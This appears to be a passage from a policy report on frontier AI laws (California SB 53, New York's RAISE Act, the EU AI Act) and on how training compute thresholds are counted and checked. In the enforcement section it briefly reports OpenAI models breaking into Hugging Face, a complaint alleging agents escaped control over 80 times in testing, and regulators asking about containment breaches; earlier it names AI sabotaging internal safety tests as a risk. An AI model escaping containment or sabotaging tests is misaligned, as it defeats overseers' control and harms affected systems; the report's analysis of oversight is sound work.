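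New York also requires large frontier developers to register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Each must file a statement naming its main owners, renew it at least every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed, so rivals and journalists will be able to see who is missing. This partly addresses a concern raised in the expert report, that companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them. However, the daily penalty for failing to file applies to anyone who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term the act doesn't define.

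### Regulating the company

Both states' laws apply a test to the model first and then to the company behind it. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in June 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed starting with the company. They would identify the largest frontier developers, for example by their spending on AI research and development, and regulate those companies' conduct.

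One reason is that compute thresholds become less useful over time. If developers improve their products by letting models compute for longer at inference, or by distilling one model into another, regulators applying a threshold to each training run have to keep working out which runs matter. A company's total spending on AI is a more stable sign that it is working at the frontier.

The other reason is that many of the risks do not belong to any one model. Thieves might steal a laboratory's research secrets, or AI systems working inside it might sabotage its safety tests. Preventing this depends on the company's security and internal controls, which are much the same whichever model it is training. American financial law already takes this approach with large banks. As Bommasani and colleagues mention, a bank with $250 billion or more in assets comes under heightened scrutiny, and officials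 do not have to classify its individual loans first.

SB 53's whistleblower chapter is a small example of how this might work. It still uses the term "foundation models" where the rest of the act now uses "frontier models", so it also covers a frontier developer's smaller models. If such a developer also made Heron, an employee responsible for managing serious safety risks could warn the attorney general about the nerve agent and be protected by the act, even though Heron is far below 10^26 operations.

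Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach can miss a small company that builds a dangerous model, and the expert report's example of DeepSeek supports this objection. The approach works only while frontier development is so expensive that few companies can afford it. If a modest company can distil most of what a leading model can do, a spending threshold misses it just as a compute threshold does. The approach is also weaker once a developer publishes or sells a model's parameters, because the developer's good conduct no longer controls what other people do with them.

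A spending threshold would also be hard to check, because private companies need not publish their research budgets and can argue about which engineers work on AI. But it would avoid the report's objection about conglomerates, which applied to ordinary business measures that ignore AI, such as headcount and the revenue measure that California and New York chose. Revenue is easier to audit than research spending, but a laboratory can build a very capable model before it sells anything.

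### Four developers

Four imaginary developers show how much depends on these choices. The costs assume the mid-2024 price of about one dollar per 10^18 operations.

| Developer | SB 53 | RAISE Act, December 2025 | RAISE Act, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with $5 billion in revenue, model of 4 × 10^26 | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |
| Start-up with $20 million in revenue, model of 1.5 × 10^26 | Lighter duties | Full duties | Lighter duties |
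| New York university with $3 billion in revenue, research model of 1.2 × 10^26 | Full duties | Exempt | Exempt |
| Company with $2 billion in revenue, distilled model of 8 × 10^24 | None | None | None |

All three texts were written for developers like the rich laboratory, and they differ only in what they require of it. If the laboratory uses the model for its own research for six months before release, the December version required a safety protocol before that use began. The other two require its framework to cover the internal use, but they don't require the report on the model until release.

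The start-up has spent $150 million of its investors' money on a single run, and its model might be the best in the world. The amendment moved it from New York's full duties to the lighter ones, which the attorney general cannot enforce with the act's civil penalties. The argument about overburdening small companies is weak here, because a company that can pay for such a run can also pay someone to write a safety framework. But if the same run had cost $90 million, the December version would not have covered the start-up, while the current laws at least require it to report incidents.

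Whether these laws cover the university depends on their exemptions and on what counts as "revenue". Few universities could afford $120 million of computing, but a large one with a hospital can easily take in more than $500 million a year. SB 53 has no exemption for research, so such a university would have the same duties as OpenAI if it trained a frontier model. New York's law would exempt it only for academic research. A Massachusetts university doing the same work partly in New York would have been exempt under the December version of that law but is not exempt under the amended one.

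The distilling company spent about $8 million training its small model on the outputs of another company's frontier model, and customers can hardly tell the two models apart. Its revenue is four times the threshold for the full duties in California and New York, but revenue matters only if a developer has a frontier model. Under New York's law as it stood in December 2025, the small model would have counted as a frontier model, but the company would have had no duties. Now the model doesn't count as one in either state, unless the computation used for the larger model is included in the smaller one's total.

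## What counts as training compute

A threshold such as 10^26 operations is exact, but applying it to a case like the distilling company's requires deciding which operations count. For some models, reasonable people could reach totals that differ by a factor of ten or twenty.

### Two ways to estimate the total

The European Commission describes two methods in the annex to its guidelines. One starts from the hardware:

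C = chips × seconds of use × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips achieve on average, and it is the hardest of the four to know. In a study for the Joint Research Centre, *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) put it at 20 to 60 percent for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. If they ran for 67 days (5.8 million seconds) at 40 percent utilisation, the total would be

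16,384 × (5.8 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

At 30 percent utilisation, the same 67 days would give 2.9 × 10^25.

Peak speed depends on how precisely the chips store numbers. A chip typically performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so using the wrong speed doubles or halves the total. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. But the EU threshold is in floating-point operations, while SB 53 also counts integer operations. A developer could therefore argue that integer operations used in training don't count toward the EU threshold, but SB 53 rules out that argument.

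The other method estimates compute from the model's architecture, usually with the 6ND formula. It suits planning because a developer can choose the number of parameters and tokens before buying computing time. Outsiders may find it harder to use because developers often treat both numbers as trade secrets. Chip records reveal less about a model's design, but they include work that doesn't count. For example, the annex lets developers leave out the recalculation of intermediate results to save memory.

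Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They would require developers to report both estimates and take the geometric mean, which is about 18 percent away from each when the gap is that size. Their annex recommends the harmonic mean instead, but the two means differ by only about 1 percent here. The Commission lets developers use any method, provided they believe the result is accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report. That margin is sensible for an estimate, but it can leave a model on the wrong side of a threshold. The imaginary model Heron has a true total of 1.2 × 10^25, so its developer could honestly report 9.3 × 10^24, which is within the margin but below the threshold for systemic-risk models.

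### Which operations to include

Under Recital 111 of the AI Act, training compute includes computation for activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission's guidelines generally count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. For the 10^23 threshold on general-purpose models, they count only computation that contributes directly to changing the parameters. A model can therefore have two different amounts of training compute under the same guidelines.

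Erben and colleagues recommend a narrower test for the 10^25 threshold. They would count a computation only if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state. They would also let developers leave out smaller operations that together make up less than 20 percent of the total, unless the regulator asks about them. They justify this by saying that compute thresholds work in orders of magnitude, but a legal threshold is an exact number. If such operations made up 19 percent of a 1.2 × 10^25 total, the developer could report about 9.7 × 10^24 and stay below the threshold.

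SB 53 covers training compute in a single sentence, which New York copied. That sentence includes compute used for later material modifications as well as the original training run, but lists no exclusions. The last column below is therefore partly inferred.

| Computation | Commission, for the 10^25 threshold | Erben and colleagues | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | Count, unless the data is public | Leave out if other models could reuse the data | Not mentioned, probably left out |
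| Failed runs and experiments | Leave out | Leave out | Probably left out |
| Reinforcement learning | Count | Count, including generating the answers | Count, but unclear on generating the answers |
| Distillation | Leave out the teacher's training | Leave out the teacher's training | Teacher's training probably left out |
| Merged models | Add up the training of all of them | Add up, counting a shared base once | Not mentioned |
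| Mixture-of-experts models | Count the operations performed | Count the operations performed | Probably the same |

The largest disagreement is over synthetic data, which is training data that another model has produced. Suppose that a company has a model with 400 billion parameters write 10 trillion tokens, and keeps the best tenth. It then trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, including the ones it kept. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, so the two steps cost

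- writing: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 8 × 10^24 FLOP
- training: 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP

The Commission would count the compute used both to generate the synthetic data, including rejected tokens, and to train the small model. The total of 1.07 × 10^25 is above the threshold. Erben and colleagues would count only the training. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data. If the company published its data, the small model's total would therefore fall to 2.7 × 10^24 without any change to the model.

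Erben and colleagues argue that reusable data is a separate product, and that a company making its own should not have a higher compute total than one that buys the same data. This is a reasonable argument about what the law should be, but a weak interpretation of the current Act because, as they acknowledge, recital 111 includes synthetic data generation in training compute.

In reinforcement learning, producing answers can take far more computation than learning from them. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and 10^11 to learn from it. Erben and colleagues would count the search, because the moves reflected the program's ability at the time and would have been much less useful for training another program. The Commission's rule on private synthetic data also supports counting this kind of computation, though it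 excludes the training of any separate model that scores the answers. SB 53 names reinforcement learning but doesn't specify which of these steps to count.

Distillation is similar to training on synthetic data, since a student model learns from a teacher's outputs. Neither the Commission nor Erben and colleagues would add the compute used to train the teacher to the student's total. The Commission does count the compute used to run the teacher to produce private data. Erben and colleagues count that compute when the teacher supplies probabilities during the student's training, but not when it writes text that others could reuse. That distinction is hard to maintain, because a developer can save and reuse probabilities too.

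Under SB 53, a student that starts from random parameters is probably not a modification of its teacher, so the distilling company does not seem to have to count the computation used to train the teacher. But a developer can also make a small model by deleting part of a large one and retraining the rest, in which case the small model starts from trained parameters. The Commission counts the computation used to train those parameters, and SB 53 probably does too if the retraining is a material modification. Two small models with the same abilities could therefore fall on opposite sides of a threshold because one started from random parameters and the other from trained ones.

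Developers can also combine several trained models into one, for example by averaging their parameters. If ten models took 9 × 10^24 FLOP each and have no common base, the Commission counts 9 × 10^25 FLOP for the combination. Erben and colleagues would count the same total if the developer averages the models, but only the largest model's 9 × 10^24 if the developer makes them the parts of a mixture-of-experts model. They concede that a developer could hide computation this way, but say they have seen no sign of it becoming common.

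A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Training one on 15 trillion tokens takes 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP if it has a trillion parameters and uses 50 billion of them per token. Putting all trillion parameters into the formula would wrongly give 9 × 10^25. The Commission avoids this error by offering the formula only for some dense models, which use every parameter for every token, and by counting the operations performed in other models.

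Failed runs are the least disputed. The Commission excludes computation that helped only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as experiments that led to a more efficient recipe. This favours laboratories that can afford many experiments, because a better recipe lowers the final model's total compute. But if a developer restarts a failed run from a saved copy, the computation that produced that copy still counts. In California, an abandoned run can still make a company a frontier developer.

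### When a changed model is a new one

To add up a model's compute, a developer also has to know where one model ends and the next begins. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to start with the large pre-training run and to include everything the developer later does to the model. The law firm Orrick explains in *EU Commission* (2025) that further training by the original developer never creates a new model, whether before or after release. This means a developer cannot split one large compute total into several smaller ones by giving each update a new name.

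This can also help developers. Developers with models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance, and the Commission applies this period to a model's whole lifecycle. A version released in late 2026 might therefore have until the same date if its developer built it on a model already on the market in early 2025.

Different rules apply to a downstream modifier. The Commission's "indicative criterion" is that the modifier becomes the provider of the changed model if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If the modifier retrains all N parameters, N cancels out:

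6 × N × (new tokens) > ⅓ × 6 × N × (original tokens)

The modifier crosses the threshold by training the model on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. The Commission chose a relative threshold to treat large and small models alike. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for any other.

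A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified model is too, and the modifier takes on the duties to assess and reduce its risks.

The criterion is a proxy for a broader standard, a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk", but it is a poor guide to systemic risk. If somebody fine-tuned Heron on a few thousand examples that made its advice on nerve agents more reliable, the systemic risk might change greatly while the computation stayed far below the one-third threshold. The word "indicative" gives the Commission some discretion, but the guidelines don't expressly provide for exceptions here, as they do in the test for generality. The criterion also applies to each modifier separately, so two unconnected companies could each add 30 percent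 without either becoming a provider.

An alternative is to measure how much the model's behaviour has changed. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring the model before and after modification on the four abilities that Burden and colleagues use to test for generality, and adding up the sizes of the differences. If Heron went from 3.8, 4.0, 3.6 and 3.9 to 4.1, 4.0, 3.6 and 3.7, the distance would be 0.3 + 0 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.5. Pacchiardi and colleagues chose this measure partly because successive changes in the same direction add up, which would help with the two companies that each add 30 percent.

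They also describe a more detailed comparison, in which both versions answer the same multiple-choice questions. The measure is

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

where 1 means the versions always choose the same answers with certainty, and 0 means they agree no more than two independent models would. This can detect a change in a single field such as chemistry, but the result depends heavily on the choice of questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the ability scores for a law about generality.

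Ability scores would miss some dangerous changes, because a model can lose its safeguards without scoring any higher on a chemistry test. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that a model's tendencies can change while its capabilities stay the same, but leave this problem for future work. They also set no cut-off, calling that a policy choice. But their approach could apply to a developer's own updates, whereas the Commission's treatment of a change depends on who made it. They would also accept compute as an easier substitute for behavioural tests if experiments showed that it predicted behavioural change. The Commission justifies its one-third criterion by the effects it expects such a modification to have, and its guidelines cite no experiments of this kind.

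### One model under all the laws

Llama 3.1 405B shows how the rules combine. Meta trained its 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Erben and colleagues also give a more detailed calculation, which accounts for the length of the training texts and comes to 4.06 × 10^25. The difference does not affect the results below. The cost again assumes mid-2024 prices.

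| Law | Compute threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10^23 | Covered |
| EU, systemic-risk model | 10^25 | Presumed covered |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26, and over $100 million | Not covered, at about $38 million |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | Not a frontier model |
| RAISE Act, both versions | 10^26 | Not a frontier model |

Another company that modified Meta's model would become a provider under the EU guidelines after adding more than 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP. Reaching that threshold would take training the whole model on 5.2 trillion further tokens, at a cost of about $13 million. Many modifiers train only a few of the parameters and keep the rest fixed, which takes about 4 operations per parameter per token instead of 6, so they could use 7.8 trillion tokens before reaching the threshold. If Meta had kept its figures secret and the modifier could not estimate them, a fallback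 threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP would apply, and a modifier training the whole model would reach it after 1.4 trillion tokens.

Actual modifications use far less compute than the one-third threshold. The Allen Institute for AI made its Tülu 405B model from Llama. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of that work, training the model to prefer better answers over worse ones, used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or roughly 1/25,000 of the threshold. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the EU's AI Office assumed when drafting the guidelines that no existing modification was large enough to bring a modifier under the systemic-risk duties. The Commission describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking.

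To come under SB 53, Meta would have to add 6.2 × 10^25 operations, or about 26 trillion tokens of ordinary training, which is more than one and a half times the original run. With reinforcement learning, 19 trillion tokens could be enough if the model first generated every token it then learned from and the generation counted, because each token would take 8 operations per parameter. Meta would have the full duties because its revenue is far above $500 million.

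Suppose an unrelated company adds 6.3 × 10^25 operations to Llama. In the EU, the company becomes the provider of a new model, whereas Meta could have done the same training without creating one. The combined total passes California's threshold of 10^26 operations, so the result appears to be a frontier model there. But California defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train the model, and neither company has. On the most natural reading, the model would have no frontier developer, and nobody would have to report its safety incidents.

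### What an outsider can check

Anyone can do these calculations for Llama because Meta published the numbers. In 2025, Erben and colleagues wrote that it was unusual for developers to report training compute. For most leading models, outsiders have to estimate it from indirect evidence.

Chips are the most visible part of training compute. Companies announce large purchases, and satellites can photograph data centres. In July 2024, xAI's site in Memphis became the first to reach 100,000 H100 chips. Those chips would take 29 days to perform 10^26 operations at 40 percent utilisation, 58 days at 20 percent and 19 days at 60 percent. An outsider can tell from this that xAI could train a frontier model there, but not whether it did, since the company could have spent the same weeks training smaller models or serving customers.

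An outsider can also estimate training compute from a model's benchmark scores, which Erben and colleagues suggest as a spot check for regulators. Such an estimate cannot show whether a model close to a threshold is above or below it, because the fortyfold difference in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found between models from one company is larger than the tenfold gap between the EU and US thresholds.

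The AI Office can require developers to provide figures that outsiders have to estimate. It sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It can compare a developer's hardware figures with its 6ND estimate, and both with the energy used. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold between estimates as evidence of non-compliance. That threshold is generous, since they found that honest estimates typically agree to within a factor of two. A dishonest developer could also understate the tokens and the chip hours by the same proportion, and the two estimates would still agree.

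The AI Office would need evidence from someone other than the developer to detect this. Cloud companies know how many chips a customer used and for how long, but about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and some developers own the ones they use. An employee could also report it. Usage logs recorded by the chips themselves, in a form inspectors could trust, would be better evidence, but the technology did not yet exist in 2025.

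Little of what the AI Office learns will reach the public. Developers submit their notifications through a confidential platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. In California and New York, a company that puts its own training compute at 9 × 10^25 operations doesn't have to file anything as a frontier developer, so there may be no official figure to dispute.

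## What legal precision gained

A definition may be worth having even if outsiders can rarely check who meets it. The case for defining regulated models by a number, such as an amount of training compute, runs roughly as follows:

1. A developer can know before training whether the law will apply to its model.
2. A regulator can check the developer's answer cheaply.
3. The number catches few companies.
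4. People who disagree about the risks of AI can agree on it.
5. For a law that imposes duties and penalties, these advantages matter more than how closely the definition tracks danger.
6. Lawmakers should therefore use a number.

Heim and Koessler defend the first three premises but accept the fifth only for some duties. The fourth premise is about politics, and the evidence for it comes from the history of the laws.

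### Before the training run

The first premise is the strongest. Large training runs use tens of thousands of chips, so developers estimate their compute in advance for their own budgets. If an estimate can be off by 30 percent, the margin the European Commission allows, a developer is unsure whether it will cross a threshold of 10^26 only when its estimate falls between about 7.7 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26. Under the EU's capability standard, it would have to forecast how good both its own model and its rivals' models will be.

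Developers are less certain of their legal status when the law counts training done after the main pre-training run. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, because researchers had measured the link between compute and performance for that run and fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent more compute. This argument has weakened as developers have come to rely more on reinforcement learning. The EU and both states count later training, so a developer that is sure of its status when a run begins may be unsure a year later. Even a count that includes later training can miss large improvements. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be equivalent to using 5 to 20 times as much training compute, yet they may add very few operations to the total.

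A company that knows the threshold in advance can also plan around it. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* mentions a worry that developers will stay just below 10^26 operations, or arrange their business to avoid the revenue threshold. Heim and Koessler answer that a developer who cuts compute also cuts capability. That is true of large cuts, but small ones reduce capability very little. If capability rises with the logarithm of compute, going from 1.1 × 10^26 operations to 9.9 × 10^25 gives up less than a twentieth of what a tenfold increase would bring. A laboratory competing to build the best model can't avoid the law this way, because its rivals will train far above the threshold.

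The second premise holds compared with the alternatives. A cloud company can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design or data, whereas a capability test needs access to the model and expert staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had only 36 people. But a check that is easy to run may still be unreliable, given the gaps in verification described in the previous section.

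### Few companies, at first

Brookings estimates that SB 53 applies to five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts thought only a few models had passed 10^26 operations.

Compute thresholds select rich companies because computing is expensive. At the chip rental price Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, which they called optimistic, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million. They also cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. If that continues, the cost after t years is

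$70 million × 2^(−t / 2.1)

which gives about $32 million in December 2026 and less than $10 million by the middle of 2030. The third premise therefore becomes less true of a fixed compute threshold every year. In California and New York, the $500 million revenue test will do more than the compute test to keep the full duties confined to a few companies.

### A number that outlived a veto

The history of the 10^26 compute threshold gives the fourth premise some support. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but a year later signed SB 53, which had the same threshold, and New York then adopted it too. A politician can accept such a threshold without taking a position on how dangerous the models above it are.

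But of the two California bills, only the one with lighter duties became law. This suggests that the politicians mainly disagreed about what large developers should have to do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on that question, centred on published safety frameworks, despite the federal government's opposition to state AI laws. There is little sign that the number produced this consensus, although it didn't hinder it.

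Lawmakers also haven't agreed on the number. The EU's threshold for systemic-risk models is ten times lower. According to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a Michigan bill has no compute threshold and instead applies to companies that spent at least $100 million over the previous year and at least $5 million on one or more individual models. A spending test is about as precise as a compute test, so the first four premises support precision more than they support compute in particular.

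### A first filter

Heim and Koessler's reservation about the fifth premise is that compute predicts risk only indirectly, through text prediction and capability, and that each link is imperfect. (The next section examines where the links fail.)

They conclude from this that, as a rule of thumb, lawmakers should attach cheaper and more provisional duties to cruder measures. A compute threshold can determine which developers must notify the government and test their models. The test results should then determine which safeguards the developers need. A law may require some precautions from the start, as long as developers can drop them if they prove unnecessary. American environmental regulators similarly measure the concentration of a contaminant first and carry out a full ecological risk assessment only if it is too high.

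SB 53 mostly follows this advice. Its thresholds determine which developers must write a safety framework, and each developer's own assessments then guide its safeguards. The EU's AI Act also follows it fairly well, since a developer can try to rebut the presumption. SB 1047 followed it less closely, because it would have required annual audits even for a harmless model above both thresholds.

Heim and Koessler allow an exception for thresholds high enough to affect only a few well-resourced companies. They were thinking of a rule requiring large cloud providers to identify their customers. SB 1047's supporters could have claimed the same exception, since the bill's $100 million condition would have excluded small developers.

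### When a rule is worth writing

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, offers an economic way to choose between the two kinds of legal test. A rule usually costs more to write, because lawmakers have to work out its content in advance. A standard costs more to use, because companies have to work out what it requires of them and a court may have to do so again later. If both tests are equally accurate, a rule is worth writing when

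extra cost of writing it < number of times people apply it × saving each time

A speed limit is easily worth the cost of writing it because millions of drivers apply it every day. Frontier models seem to be the opposite case, since there are only a few dozen of them, they differ in ways that matter, and their developers can afford lawyers. If finding a good threshold cost $20 million in research and hearings, and applying a standard cost $500,000 more per model than applying the threshold, the rule would pay for itself only after 40 models.

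Every developer has to find out whether the law applies to it, including the many whose models are far below the frontier, so a count of covered models leaves out most of those who use the definition. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, most developers can find out with one multiplication. Under a capability standard, some would need legal advice to learn that they had no duties. The EU's threshold of 10^23 operations for general-purpose models is easier to justify on these grounds, because many more developers are close to it.

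The thresholds were also cheap to draft because little research went into them. California took its figure from an interim federal rule, and the European Commission supported its 10^23 threshold with eight models. Skipping the research saves money during drafting, but the public may be worse off later if the rule covers harmless models or misses dangerous ones.

Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a law when they can easily find out what it requires before they act. This matters for AI models because a developer that learns of its duties only after training can't go back and secure the training run.

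These points favour using both kinds of test. Officials can judge the few models at the frontier one by one, but the much larger number of developers below it need a rule they can use to confirm that they are not covered. Heim and Koessler's first filter has the same structure, although they arrived at it by considering risk.

### Fair notice

If a law can fine a company, fairness also requires that the company be able to tell in advance whether the law applies to it. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that punished public contractors for paying less than the "current rate" of wages in the locality. Contractors could not know which of several rates counted, or where the locality ended. The EU's reference to the "most advanced" models poses a similar difficulty, because whether a developer's model qualifies depends on what other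 companies have built.

American courts tolerate more vagueness in civil business regulation than in criminal law, and SB 53's penalties are civil, so California could probably have used a looser definition without losing in court. The practical argument for notice is stronger in the EU, where the maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*), whichever is higher (Faisal 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). A developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP knows that the presumption applies, but one below the threshold with an unusually good model may have to guess how its model will be classified.

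A regulator can also give notice without a numerical threshold. When the Commission designates a model individually, it addresses a decision to the developer, who then knows that the model is covered. But a designation based on an evaluation can come only after the model exists, whereas developers can tell from a compute threshold before training whether a model will be covered.

### The first year of enforcement

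SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026, and its main test so far concerns rules that a company wrote for itself. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, in which it promised to assess each new model for the dangers of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assign the model one of three risk tiers for each danger. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026) reports a claim by the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, that OpenAI then broke the law at least three times. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. It assessed them under an older internal framework, but according to the Midas Project, that framework doesn't cover loss of control.

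OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It said the older framework was the foundation of its safety work and the newer one explained how that work meets regulatory requirements. The Midas Project has the simpler argument, because the act requires a large developer to follow its published framework. No penalty under SB 53 was publicly known by early December 2026.

The act was less useful after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. State officials said the incident did not meet its reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The problem was the act's definition of a reportable incident. In August, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models still in training or evaluation for serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

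California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, instead sued OpenAI under laws that don't depend on training compute. He opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The lawsuit followed on 16 November, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (2026). The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition law lets the state sue over business conduct that breaks other laws, so the case could still involve SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered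 the state's subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

The EU's AI Office can get answers more directly. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and restrict access to them, and it can fine a company just for refusing a request for information. A Commission spokesman said on 11 September that it could even recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result. Faisal, citing Bloomberg, writes that the first formal cases against the two companies could open in December or January.

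### What needed the number

| Result | Needed a law about AI? | Needed a precise definition? |
|---|---|---|
| California's suit against OpenAI | No, on the two grounds its title page cites | No |
| The AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes | Hardly |
| OpenAI's duty to follow its own framework | Yes | Hardly |
| The presumption that a model above 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities | Yes | Yes |
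| Smaller developers' knowledge that they have few or no duties | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI and Anthropic would count as frontier developers under almost any definition, including the loose ones of 2023, so a law that applied to "developers of the most capable models" could have imposed the same duties on them. Brookings notes that much of SB 53 codifies what large companies already said they did, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) credits mandatory transparency with holding developers to such commitments. That benefit comes from the legal duty and doesn't depend on how the law defines a frontier developer.

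The reported disputes about these cases have also concerned other terms. In Europe, lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers research and testing. In California, the difficulty was deciding what counts as a critical safety incident. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, still lists which companies such policies should cover among the design choices facing California.

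Precision most clearly helps companies that seldom appear in enforcement news. A developer planning a run of 10^24 operations can see that it is far below California's threshold and proceed. An enforcement case will test the threshold itself when it involves a company close to it, such as a start-up that estimated 9 × 10^25 operations, told nobody, and then had a serious incident.

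## Where training compute and capability come apart

A start-up that stops training at 9 × 10^25 operations has no duties as a frontier developer under California's law, while one that continues to 1.1 × 10^26 has several. Few people would expect the second model to be much more dangerous than the first. Lawmakers set the threshold anyway because they assumed that, across all models, capability follows training compute closely enough for one number to separate the models a law should cover from those it can leave alone. That assumption fails when a model trained with a lot of compute has unremarkable abilities, or when a model is highly capable despite using little.

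### How many models cross a fixed line

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will pass the EU and US thresholds by 2028. It projects the total computation developers will use for training, divides it among models of different sizes according to the pattern of past years, and counts the models above each threshold. The figures for 2026 and 2028 are medians.

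| Date | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (their count) | About 30 | 2 |
| End of 2026 (forecast) | 77 | 24 |
| End of 2028 (forecast) | 165 | 81 |

The forecast has a wide 90 percent interval, from 103 to 306 models above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2028. But the count is clearly rising, and the medians imply about 44 new models a year above the threshold in 2027 and 2028.

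Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), from a research group that keeps a database of AI models, starts instead with the largest training run of each year, which it projects from investment, chip prices and the length of the run. It then estimates the smaller runs from the historical pattern. It projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, against Kumar and Manning's 24. The two forecasts are close given that Epoch AI's own range is 10 to 80, depending mostly on how much companies invest. But both extrapolate from much the same history, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

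Published counts of existing models also differ. Epoch AI lists 33 models that it believes passed 10^25, and another 22 that it thinks fell short but cannot rule out. The list contains nothing newer than mid-2025, so it cannot show whether the forecast of 77 was right. Eight of the 33 have no compute figure. Kumar and Manning counted two models above 10^26 in April 2025, but Epoch AI gives a figure that high for only one model released by then, xAI's Grok-3. Epoch AI lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released a month later, at 1.5 × 10^26 but thinks the true figure could be as low as 5 × 10^25.

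Much of the uncertainty about which models cross a compute threshold comes from secrecy. When a developer publishes nothing, Epoch AI often infers compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. An error that large could put Claude 3 Opus or Gemini 1.5 Pro, both estimated at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, below the EU threshold of 10^25. The number of models above a threshold also depends on the counting rules. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-R1 and its base model as one model, and its forecast covers only "notable" models, such as highly cited or widely used ones. Of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025, only 156 were notable. The European Commission has to publish a list of systemic-risk models, which would settle part of the question for Europe.

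Training runs of this size have since become routine. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could repeat GPT-4's training 23 times a month. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the site could reach the EU threshold in about fifteen hours and the American one in about six days.

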